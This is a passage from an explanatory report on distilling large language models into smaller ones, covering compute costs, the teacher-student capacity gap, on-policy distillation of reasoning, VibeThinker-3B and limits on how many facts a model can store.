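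However, all of those teachers shared one design and one dataset, and the students were tested on the same kind of text. Lu and Liu (*Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, 2026) trained 24 teachers and used each to teach a student with 1.7 billion parameters. Three of the teachers, with 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, had almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss), between 10.0 and 10.3. On text like the training text, they improved the student's perplexity by 3.3%, 3.0% and 3.2%, which fits the Apple result well. On 11 other collections of text, the gains were 7.6%, 6.1% and 5.4%. The teacher's loss seems to predict the student's loss well on familiar text, but it is a weaker guide to how well the student generalises.

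### Who pays for the teacher?

Using the usual approximations, the compute for producing one student from scratch is

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

where $N_T$ and $D_T$ are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third for training the teacher.

Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes $1.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP. If its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, training the teacher takes $1.2\times10^{22}$ FLOP and running it on the student's data takes $4\times10^{21}$. Together, these use about 14 times as much compute as training the student alone. If the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for ten such students, the total per student falls to about 2.3 times the compute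 of its own training. If somebody else has already trained the teacher and published the probabilities, the developer only needs the compute to train the student.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training under each of these arrangements. When the teacher already existed, distillation gave a better student for the same compute, up to a limit. For a student with 500 million parameters and a target loss of 2.4, distillation took about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training. For one with 10 billion parameters and a target of 2.2, it took about half. (They attach both figures to the case in which the developer also pays to train the teacher, but that contradicts their own finding that this case always costs more, so the label is probably a mistake.)

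When the compute budget for a single student also had to cover its teacher, training on data alone gave a lower loss than learning from the teacher at every budget tested except very large ones, where the two methods did equally well. This isn't surprising, because otherwise the best way to lower a model's loss would be to spend much of the budget on a different model.

Distillation keeps its advantage for more training tokens when the student is larger. Based on the published coefficients, distillation from a teacher with a loss of 2.0 stops beating learning from data alone at around 300 billion tokens for a student with 198 million parameters, and at around 600 billion for a student with 1.82 billion. The larger student also uses about nine times as much compute per token, so its limit is nearly 20 times as high when measured in compute. These figures are rough because the loss curves for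 distillation and learning from data alone are very close together where they cross.

Past that point, ordinary training does better unless the developer switches to a teacher that suits the student. Even with the ideal teacher, the advantage disappears as text and compute increase. A teacher changes how quickly the student learns but doesn't add parameters, so the student still can't get below the lowest loss that ordinary training could reach at its size. When Busbridge and colleagues applied their formula to the case of unlimited text, they got about the same lowest loss for distilled and ordinarily trained models, from 100 million to 100 billion parameters.

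*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral, a French AI company, made models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from its existing 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3.1. The company removed the least important parts of the larger model, then trained the smaller network to match the original's probabilities. It repeated this for each smaller size. The models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

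Even with 3 trillion training tokens and the compute for running the teacher included, the 14-billion-parameter model would have taken about an eighth of the compute needed to train a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens. It scored higher than the Qwen3 model of the same size on the MATH benchmark (67.6 to 62.0) and lower on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU (82.0 to 83.7). Some of the reduction in compute came from starting with the larger model's parameters rather than from distillation, and the estimate excludes the compute the company had already used to train Mistral Small 3.1.

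When scaling laws are read from large models down to small ones, the saving from learning from a larger model is real, but it depends on which compute is counted. A forecaster who counts only the student's compute will conclude that an ability now takes little compute, while one who counts all the compute behind it may find that it takes more than before. The right count depends on the forecast. The teacher's training can be left out when predicting what a small company can build next year from an existing model, because that compute has already been spent, but it has to be included when predicting what the same company could build if nobody had trained a large model.

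Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that many powerful models are proprietary, so outsiders often have to train on text the teacher generated instead of on its probabilities. The Apple team expects its broader findings to carry over to that method but didn't test it.

### The capacity gap

Beyond some point, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. Forecasters therefore can't assume that each new frontier model will be a better teacher than the last. The distillation law includes this effect because improving the teacher lowers the first term of the formula but raises the shortfall.

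The table applies the published coefficients to a student with 198 million parameters that learns from 512 billion tokens. The teacher sizes assume 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Teacher's loss | Teacher's approximate size | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.9 billion parameters | 2.46 |
| 2.3 | 1.4 billion | 2.43 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 2.42 |
| 2.1 | 4.2 billion | 2.43 |
| 2.0 | 8 billion | 2.45 |
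| No teacher | – | 2.44 |

The best teacher is about 12 times the student's size. With a teacher 40 times its size, the student does slightly worse than it would alone. These differences are no bigger than the formula's typical error, so the table is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the exact best teacher. The researchers also saw the pattern directly in their runs, where students matched their teachers less closely as the teachers improved, especially on the tokens where the teacher was most confident.

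Busbridge and colleagues proved that a capacity gap can arise in a much simpler kind of model. Their argument works with just two patterns. Suppose the truth combines them with strengths 3 and 4, and no model can have a total strength (the square root of the sum of the squares) above 3. A teacher that can represent only the first pattern learns it with strength 3. A teacher that can represent both has to divide its strength between them, and does best with 1.8 and 2.4. The second teacher is better, with an error of 2 instead of 4. But a student that can represent only the first pattern copies 3 from the worse teacher and 1.8 from the better one, so the better teacher raises the student's error from 4 to about 4.2.

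The proof shows that the effect is possible, but large language models may not have to trade off patterns this way. The team also reproduced the gap in small neural networks on an artificial task. It appeared both when the teacher got larger and when a teacher of fixed size trained on more examples, so a difference in size isn't the only cause.

Earlier work had treated the gap between teacher and student as one of size. Zhang and colleagues distilled GPT-2 and Pythia models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and found that the best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times the student's size, which they called the law of capacity gap. When they tested this on larger models, a student with about 3 billion parameters scored 28.5 on MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 26.8 with a 13-billion-parameter one. Both scores are only a little above the 25 that random guessing would give.

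Zhang and colleagues made each student by cutting down its teacher, so for a given student size, a larger teacher meant removing more of the original network. That could make large teachers look worse even if their probabilities were just as useful. Busbridge and colleagues regard the rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has the usual balance of model size and training text. Even then, the same ratio doesn't apply. For the student in the table, the rule would give a teacher of about 0.5 billion parameters, with a loss near 2.54. Under the distillation law, a student trained with that teacher would do much worse than one trained without a teacher.

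Newer evidence suggests that the gap exists but is fairly mild. Lu and Liu trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher by 3.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter teacher by 2.8%. These gains are relative to a baseline accuracy of about 40%, so the best and worst differ by well under one percentage point. Lu and Liu also tried several settings for each teacher and reported the best one for each kind of test, which probably inflates all the gains a little.

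On text like the training text, the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's perplexity most after 80 billion tokens of training, by 4.3%. After 300 billion tokens the improvement was 4.0%, which looks more like levelling off than a serious decline.

Mistral found the gap in a commercial setting. In pretraining, a stronger teacher didn't produce a stronger student, so the company used Mistral Small 3.1 rather than the stronger Mistral Medium 3. The students started out as cut-down copies of Mistral Small, so that model may simply have been easier for them to imitate. The stronger teacher did help in the later stage, when the models learned to follow instructions. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) treats how much the gap matters in practice for teaching reasoning as an open question.

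Developers can work around the gap between teacher and student by choosing a weaker teacher, stopping the teacher's training early or distilling through a model of intermediate size. The gap therefore gives little reason to expect small models to get worse as the frontier advances, but it could still keep them from matching a given improvement in the best model.

### How a student can beat its teacher

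In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, some students had a lower loss than the model that taught them. This happened when the student was larger than the teacher and had learned from a moderate amount of text. With much more text, the student's loss rose again towards the teacher's. The team explains that a large enough student eventually reproduces the teacher, mistakes included, if it sees enough of the teacher's answers, but they don't explain why the student does better at first. One plausible reason is that a teacher's regular patterns are easier to learn than its random errors.

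Because the shortfall in their formula is always positive, the predicted student loss is always above the teacher's. So although the law predicts most losses closely, it is a poor guide to how far students can surpass their teachers.

A student can also benefit from learning from real text alongside its teacher. Lu and Liu combined the distillation loss with the ordinary loss, so their students learned from both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next word. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, smaller and trained on less text than the student, raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3%. Such a weak teacher worked best when its probabilities received only a fifth of the weight in the combined loss.

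Researchers disagree about whether mixing is better. Lu and Liu found that it usually was, Mistral found that the teacher's probabilities alone worked best, and the Apple team saw no clear difference. Differences in the teachers' strength may explain much of the disagreement. With Lu and Liu's 8-billion-parameter teachers, the best setting usually put most, and sometimes all, of the weight on the teacher.

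A student can also learn from a teacher of its own size. Lu and Liu gave a teacher and student the same design and amount of text, varying only their random starting point and the order of the text. The student still improved by 1.0% on familiar text and 3.5% on other text. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li have suggested why. Often any one of several clues would be enough to predict an answer, but a single model tends to learn only some of them, depending partly on chance. A new student learns some clues on its own and others from its teacher, so it ends up with more than either would have found alone.

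A student model can beat its teacher on particular benchmarks without being better in general. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 on MATH, against 55.8 for its teacher, but on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 74.9 against the teacher's 79.3. A change in the mix of training text could produce this pattern.

### Does training or size hold small models back?

If a small model gets much better when a teacher trains it, it must have been large enough for the ability all along. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) give a striking example in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, where they studied how good a model can get with very little text but unlimited compute. Their dataset had only 200 million tokens, and most of their models had 300 million parameters.

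Repeating the text more often or making the model larger soon stopped helping, because the models memorised the text. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem with much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small. With this change, their best 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, and larger models did better. From a fitted curve, they estimated that a single model of unlimited size would have a loss of 3.43.

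The researchers then trained eight models of 300 million parameters each, with different random starting points and text orders, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble had a loss of 3.32, below the estimated limit for an infinitely large single model. To distill the ensemble, they had it write new text and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the original. This student reached a loss of 3.36, also below the estimated limit, and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters.

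Much of this gain did not require a large model. A new 300-million-parameter student trained with extra text from a single model of the same size reached a loss of about 3.43, equal to the estimated limit. The gains carried over to benchmarks, though only to three easy ones, where the best distilled model beat the 300-million-parameter model trained without the stronger weight decay by around 7%.

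In this experiment, training clearly mattered more than size. A network with 300 million parameters could model the text much better than it did after ordinary training, even with careful tuning and unlimited repetition of the data. Calling the student "eight times smaller" than the ensemble is a little misleading, because each member of the ensemble was the same size as the student. The result shows that a small model can absorb what several small models learned separately, but it is weaker evidence about whether a small model could absorb what one very large model learned from trillions of tokens.

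The experiment also used unusually little text. Its models were trained on about two thirds of a token per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule recommends 20, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets more than 2,000. A model trained on so little text per parameter is unlikely to be limited by its size.

The student in the table above is at the other extreme, with about 2,600 tokens per parameter. The Apple team's formulas predict that it would reach a loss of 2.44 with ordinary training, 2.42 with the best teacher, and 2.38 even with unlimited text. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches 2.0 after 160 billion tokens, less than a third of the text that the small model used. At least on loss, the student's size is the main limit here, and a better teacher can't help much.

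Most small models that companies release today are closer to this second case, because developers overtrain them heavily. A teacher can still greatly reduce the text and compute such a model needs, as it did for Mistral, but these results give little reason to expect a much lower loss than long ordinary training would reach. Large models are more likely to run short of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3%, so their method may help the largest models more than the small ones.

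## Can a small model learn to reason from a large one?

Reasoning is the skill developers have tried hardest to pass from large models to small ones. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often at length, and developers can train a smaller model on that working as they would on any other text.

### The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

The first large public test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models that had learned from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples, then trained existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families to predict that text. The smaller models learned only from the text, not from the probabilities R1 assigned to possible next words. DeepSeek also did not train them with reinforcement learning,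 in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

The table compares R1 with its four Qwen students. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. The "majority vote" column shows how often a model's most common answer was right when it tried each AIME problem 64 times.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
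|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion parameters | 79.8% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The AIME score falls from 72.6% for the largest student to 28.9% for the smallest, while the score on MATH-500, an easier test, falls only from 94.3% to 83.9%. However, the smallest student gives 2.8 times as many wrong answers as the largest on MATH-500, close to the ratio of 2.6 on AIME. The drop in score is smaller on MATH-500 because the largest student gets so few questions wrong. A small model that scores within about ten points of a large one on an easy benchmark may therefore be much further behind on a hard one.

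With majority voting, the 7-billion-parameter student matched the 32-billion one at 83.3%, but it was much less likely than the larger model to reach the right answer in a single attempt. The smallest student still solved only about half of the problems.

The two smallest students started from Qwen models already specialised in mathematics, while the larger two started from general ones, so the mathematics scores probably understate the effect of size. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives about 25%, the smallest student scored 33.8%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 49.9% on GPQA Diamond but only 9.3% on AIME.

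DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without R1's text, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science. This version scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, well below the student that learned from R1. The two versions differed in both training text and compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution. The student also benefited indirectly from the work of developing R1's reasoning, which took about 147,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $294,000, not counting the base model.

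Reinforcement learning did not improve accuracy in DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The models' answers only got longer and more repetitive, and DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large model. DeepSeek's paper also reports a partial counterexample. Another 7-billion-parameter model, pretrained for mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. A model's prior training seems to matter as well as its size.

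Newer small models have beaten all of these scores. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a later DeepSeek student with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on AIME 2024, higher than the original R1. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, also above R1, with 0.6% as many parameters. The older scores are still useful for comparing model sizes under one recipe, but they are far below what models of those sizes can now achieve.

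### Learning from scored attempts

A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions never learns to recover from its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher wouldn't make, it has to continue from a point its training didn't cover, and further errors become more likely. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training the student on its own attempts, but each attempt provides only one piece of feedback, whether it was right or wrong.

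On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with detailed feedback. Thinking Machines Lab compares it to learning chess from a teacher who grades each of your moves, instead of watching a grandmaster play or only finding out whether you won. One round of training works like this:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
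3. Each token gets a score, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The updated student then writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

In the earlier coffee example, the student gave "cup", "mug" and "shoe" probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the teacher gave them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If the student writes "shoe", the score is $\log 0.05 - \log 0.30$, or about -1.79. The score is +0.56 for "mug" and +0.18 for "cup". Weighted by how often the student writes each word, the scores average -0.33.

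Without the minus sign, that average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)=\sum_a p_S(a)\,\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)}$$

Here $p_S(a)$ and $p_T(a)$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for word $a$. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and large when the student often writes words that have low probability under the teacher.

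Ordinary distillation weights words by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL divergence weights them by the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't. The student therefore tends to settle on one of the teacher's approaches instead of spreading its probability over several. The student also can't learn a step it never tries, which is one reason developers usually train it on written solutions first.

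In one example, a 4-billion-parameter student solved a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning received the lowest scores. The wrong final answer received little or no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained on 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised the score to 70%. The lab extrapolated that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million worked solutions to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the compute if the solutions already exist, and a thirtieth if the teacher has to generate them. The ninefold saving is closer to eighteenfold in GPU hours,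 because scoring finished text is easy to run in parallel.

The Qwen team had reported a similar reduction in compute compared with reinforcement learning. On the same test, on-policy distillation raised a model's score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning raised the same model's score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours.

All these comparisons cover only the last stage of training. By Thinking Machines Lab's own figures, generating the first 400,000 solutions and training on them took about seven times as much compute as the on-policy stage. None of the totals includes the compute used to train the teacher.

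Another of the lab's experiments suggests why reasoning takes so much less compute to pass on than to discover. The researchers improved a model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. The two models were the same size, so size can't explain the saving. The lab thinks most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for good strategies, and a student can skip that search once another model has found them. If that's right, new reasoning methods could spread quickly to any model large enough to use them.

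### What smaller students fail to learn

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested how much reasoning ability students keep as they get smaller, using Qwen3-8B to teach models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. When the models reasoned at length, the students reached 76%, 46% and 34% of the teacher's accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. When they answered without a separate reasoning phase, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55%, but the teacher was much weaker in that mode.

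On-policy distillation mostly made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. On every benchmark, a student's single-attempt accuracy after distillation was lower than the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before it. Problems the student had not solved in any of those attempts accounted for at most an eighth of the gain.

This limit wasn't absolute. After training, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 70% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once, up from 40%. The long-reasoning students had also trained on worked solutions before the researchers measured their starting performance, so the finding applies only to the on-policy stage of distillation.

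The students that reasoned at length also stopped finishing their answers. After a few training steps, most of their responses ran to the length limit, sometimes long after the correct value had appeared in the working. When a student did end its reasoning, the teacher usually assigned that ending a high probability. But in a typical response that ran to the limit, the teacher never assigned stopping a probability above about one in ten million, so the scores did not push the student to finish.

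Training then kept the endings that followed a correct answer and removed most of the others. Early on, about 52% of the 4-billion-parameter student's endings followed a correct answer. For the smallest student the figure was 4%, and it lost nearly all of its endings. The training method seems partly at fault, because it included no reward for reaching a correct answer. Adding one might have taught the students to finish.

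*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) also found that standard on-policy distillation gave students only part of the improvement that an 8-billion-parameter teacher had gained from reinforcement learning. The paper recommends training students differently on problems they never solve and problems they sometimes solve, because indiscriminately imitating the teacher on the second kind can suppress correct behaviour they have already learned.

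### How large should the teacher be?

In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave basic instruction training to five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They then used reinforcement learning on 14,800 mathematics problems to turn a copy of each model into an expert. Each expert taught a student of every size, making 25 pairs, and the researchers tested the students on about 6,300 other problems.

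Accuracy at first rose almost linearly with $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the current student and its starting point. $d$ measures how far training has changed the student, not how close the student is to the teacher. Linear fits explained between 93% and 99% of the variation in accuracy over the first 30 measurements.

Accuracy should be roughly linear in the square root of the divergence when a model's parameters change only slightly, because accuracy changes roughly in proportion to the parameter change, while the divergence grows with its square. Later progress was irregular. Some students got worse even though the scores from their teachers kept improving, so better imitation had stopped producing better answers.

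The team also fitted a formula for each student's best accuracy:

$$1-G = 0.97\,N_S^{-0.30}\,N_T^{\,0.27}\,(1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

$G$ and $G_T$ are the accuracies of the student and teacher, written as fractions, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ are their sizes in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula replaces the teacher's size and accuracy with those of an expert the same size as the student.

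With everything else fixed, halving the teacher's error rate nearly halves the student's, and doubling the student's size removes about 19% of its errors. When fitted without the largest students and teachers, the formula predicted their results to within 0.7 percentage points. That is good accuracy, but the extrapolation was only from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

The positive exponent on $N_T$ means that if two teachers are equally accurate, the smaller one should teach better. To test this, the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter student two teachers. A 3-billion-parameter model taken from early in its reinforcement learning scored 66.0% and brought the student to 73.8%. A fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 63.6% but brought the student to 77.5%. The formula had predicted student scores of 74.1% and 77.1%.

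However, a teacher's size may matter less than how much it has gained from reinforcement learning. The less effective teacher had completed only a tenth of that training, and after finishing, it brought the student to 80.3%. In another comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from a smaller expert outscored that expert, 53.0% to 39.8%, but taught a 3-billion-parameter student slightly worse than the expert did. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also hadn't completed reinforcement learning of its own.

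The formula implies that a 14-billion-parameter expert is no more useful to a 0.5-billion-parameter student than an expert of the student's own size. This treatment of larger teachers is the most important part of the formula for anyone predicting small models from large ones. The researchers built this limit into the formula because of patterns in their results, so the formula's good fit doesn't independently confirm it.

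The results support some such limit, at least for the smallest students. The 0.5-billion-parameter student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. Reinforcement learning without a teacher took a model of that size to 39.8%, which is higher than the student reached with either of the two larger teachers. But the 7-billion-parameter student kept improving as its teachers got larger, from 72.7% to 81.9%, so the limit may be less strict for larger students.

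Small teachers also helped much larger students. In all ten pairs where the teacher was smaller, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. In the most extreme case, the 0.5-billion-parameter expert, which scored 39.8%, helped the 14-billion-parameter student reach 77.7%.

The large student already had most of that ability, though. Judging from other figures in the paper, it started at around 72%, so the tiny teacher added about six percentage points, compared with about 15 from a teacher of the student's own size. Still, reasoning gains can transfer from small models to large ones as well as from large to small. A developer could run reinforcement learning once on a small model and reuse the result for bigger ones, although running it directly on the bigger model gave higher scores.

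Bao and colleagues studied only one model family and one kind of task, with one training run per pair. They limited answers to 2,000 tokens, and modern reasoning models often write far more. The test had about 6,300 problems, so the smallest student's three-point drop probably isn't due to chance in which problems were chosen, but another training run might give a different result.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, found a similar limit at an earlier stage of training. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter student continue passages of mathematical text while a teacher scored what it wrote. A 4-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's average accuracy on MATH-500 from 18.5% to 30.5%, and a 14-billion-parameter one raised it to 29.9%. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the student scored slightly higher with the larger teacher (8.0% against 7.0%).

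The teachers themselves scored 21.3% and 68.6% on MATH-500. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the student may have been too small to absorb the finer detail in the larger teacher's probabilities. Alternatively, the two teachers may have given similar scores to the kind of text this student writes. The test counted only answers in a particular format, and none of the models had instruction training, so some of the student's gain may have come from learning that format.

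For the main compute comparison in its 2025 experiments, Thinking Machines Lab used an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better than a 32-billion-parameter one. However, the lab counted the compute of the larger teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the most accurate teacher tested was the least effective for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. It argues that a teacher's effectiveness depends on whether its scores separate the student's correct attempts from the incorrect ones.

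A mismatch can also arise when students learn from written solutions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long, elaborate reasoning. Developers may be able to reduce such mismatches by adapting the teacher to the student before distillation begins, as *TeacherGRPO* (2026) does.

Small models can still learn from very large teachers. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from a model about 450 times its size and beat GPT-4o on AIME, though a smaller teacher might have produced an even better student.

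### VibeThinker-3B

In June 2026, researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that comes close to much larger models in competition mathematics and programming. The table gives some of the scores Xu and colleagues reported.

| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
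| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (harder mathematics) | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues also report a score of 97.1 on AIME 2026 when the model attempts each problem 32 times, checks the main claims in each attempt, and gives more weight to answers whose claims pass. This uses far more compute per problem, so the single-attempt scores are a fairer measure of how much ability fits in 3 billion parameters.

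VibeThinker's developers suggest that it scored poorly on GPQA because broad knowledge needs many parameters, while reasoning needs few. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger and scored six points higher. VibeThinker's heavy focus on mathematics and programming, or the older coding model it started from, may also have lowered its score. It seems to have weaknesses besides knowledge, too. It nearly matched DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench but trailed it by about ten points on OJBench, a harder programming test.

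VibeThinker learned to reason with help from other models. Its developers began with existing problems that had reliable answers or tests and created variations on them. "Strong teacher models" then wrote several solutions to each problem. When a new problem had no known answer, the developers used the teachers' most common answer as the label. They filtered out bad solutions and trained the small model on the rest.

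After this, the model practised through reinforcement learning, first on mathematics, then on programming and science. Its developers next trained it on the best solutions from these stages and finished with reinforcement learning on following instructions. DeepSeek had skipped reinforcement learning for its own student models but expected that it could improve them substantially, and VibeThinker's results fit that expectation.

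The developers don't name the teachers or give their sizes. The teachers were almost certainly larger, because few models with 3 billion parameters could have written good solutions to such hard problems. The developers also give no scores for a version trained without the teachers' solutions, so we can't tell how much of the final ability depended on them. VibeThinker is strong evidence that a model with 3 billion parameters can do this kind of reasoning, but not that a small model could have learned it without a teacher.

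Such a model might just be tuned to the benchmarks. The developers removed training examples that shared runs of words with test questions, but this kind of filter misses paraphrases, as DeepSeek acknowledged about its own filter. The risk is greater when developers create training problems by rewriting existing ones, because a rewritten problem could closely resemble a test question without sharing its wording.

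Xu and colleagues tested the model on LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model had four tries at each of 32 problems, and its code passed all the hidden tests in 123 of 128 submissions. GPT-5.2 did so in 122, Claude Opus 4.6 in 111 and GPT-5.3-Codex in all 128.

The problems were so recent that memorised answers probably don't explain that result. But 32 problems is a small sample, and several models came close to a perfect score, so the test can't distinguish well between the strongest ones. LeetCode problems are also similar in style to those VibeThinker trained on. The model could be good at short, self-contained problems with checkable answers and still struggle with a large codebase or an open-ended research task.

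## Which abilities need many parameters?

VibeThinker-3B's developers attribute its weaker science scores to a lack of knowledge. A model that has learned multiplication can work out 17 × 24 without having seen it. But a fact such as Hunan Normal University's founding in 1938 doesn't follow from anything else the model has learned, so training has to store it in the parameters, which have limited capacity.

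### How many facts fit in a model

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) includes a short proof of the limit. Suppose a model has $W$ parameters and uses $b$ bits of memory for each. It has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings, so it can give at most that many different sets of answers. A list of $F$ questions with $V$ possible answers each has $V^F$ possible answer keys. A model that could learn any of them needs a different setting for each one, so

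$$W \ge \frac{F\log_2 V}{b}$$

If a university could have opened in any of about 500 years, its founding date takes about 9 bits to store. A billion such dates take 9 billion bits, so a model with 16 bits per parameter needs at least 560 million parameters to hold them. Better text or a better training method could change the size floors calculated earlier from loss curves, but can't change this one.

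Real models store far less than 16 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much they store by training them on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Because the details were random, a model could only memorise them, and the researchers knew exactly how much there was to memorise. Each person's details, excluding the name, come to about 47.6 bits, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reused the test. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated from the models' accuracy how many bits they had stored. Models of many sizes and shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact around 1,000 times in varied wording.

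Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens instead of sentences. Each random token takes a known number of bits to write. A model that has memorised a string predicts its tokens well, so someone with the model can write the string in fewer bits. The total number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. As the researchers added more strings, this total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits of memory for each parameter instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

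The two results differ partly because the tasks differ. The biography models also had to learn the sentences around the facts, and they could answer questions about what they had stored. This makes 2 bits per parameter the better estimate for forecasting usable knowledge. The capacities that Morris and colleagues list are for models with at most 7 million parameters, so applying them to a 7-billion-parameter model is a thousandfold extrapolation.

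The table shows how much a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at each rate, with the number of invented people this would cover.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 530 million |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits | 290 million |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits | 150 million |
| Model compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits | 100 million |

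Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they estimate contain 20.5 billion words in total. This comparison is a rough guess, since nobody has counted the facts in a textbook.

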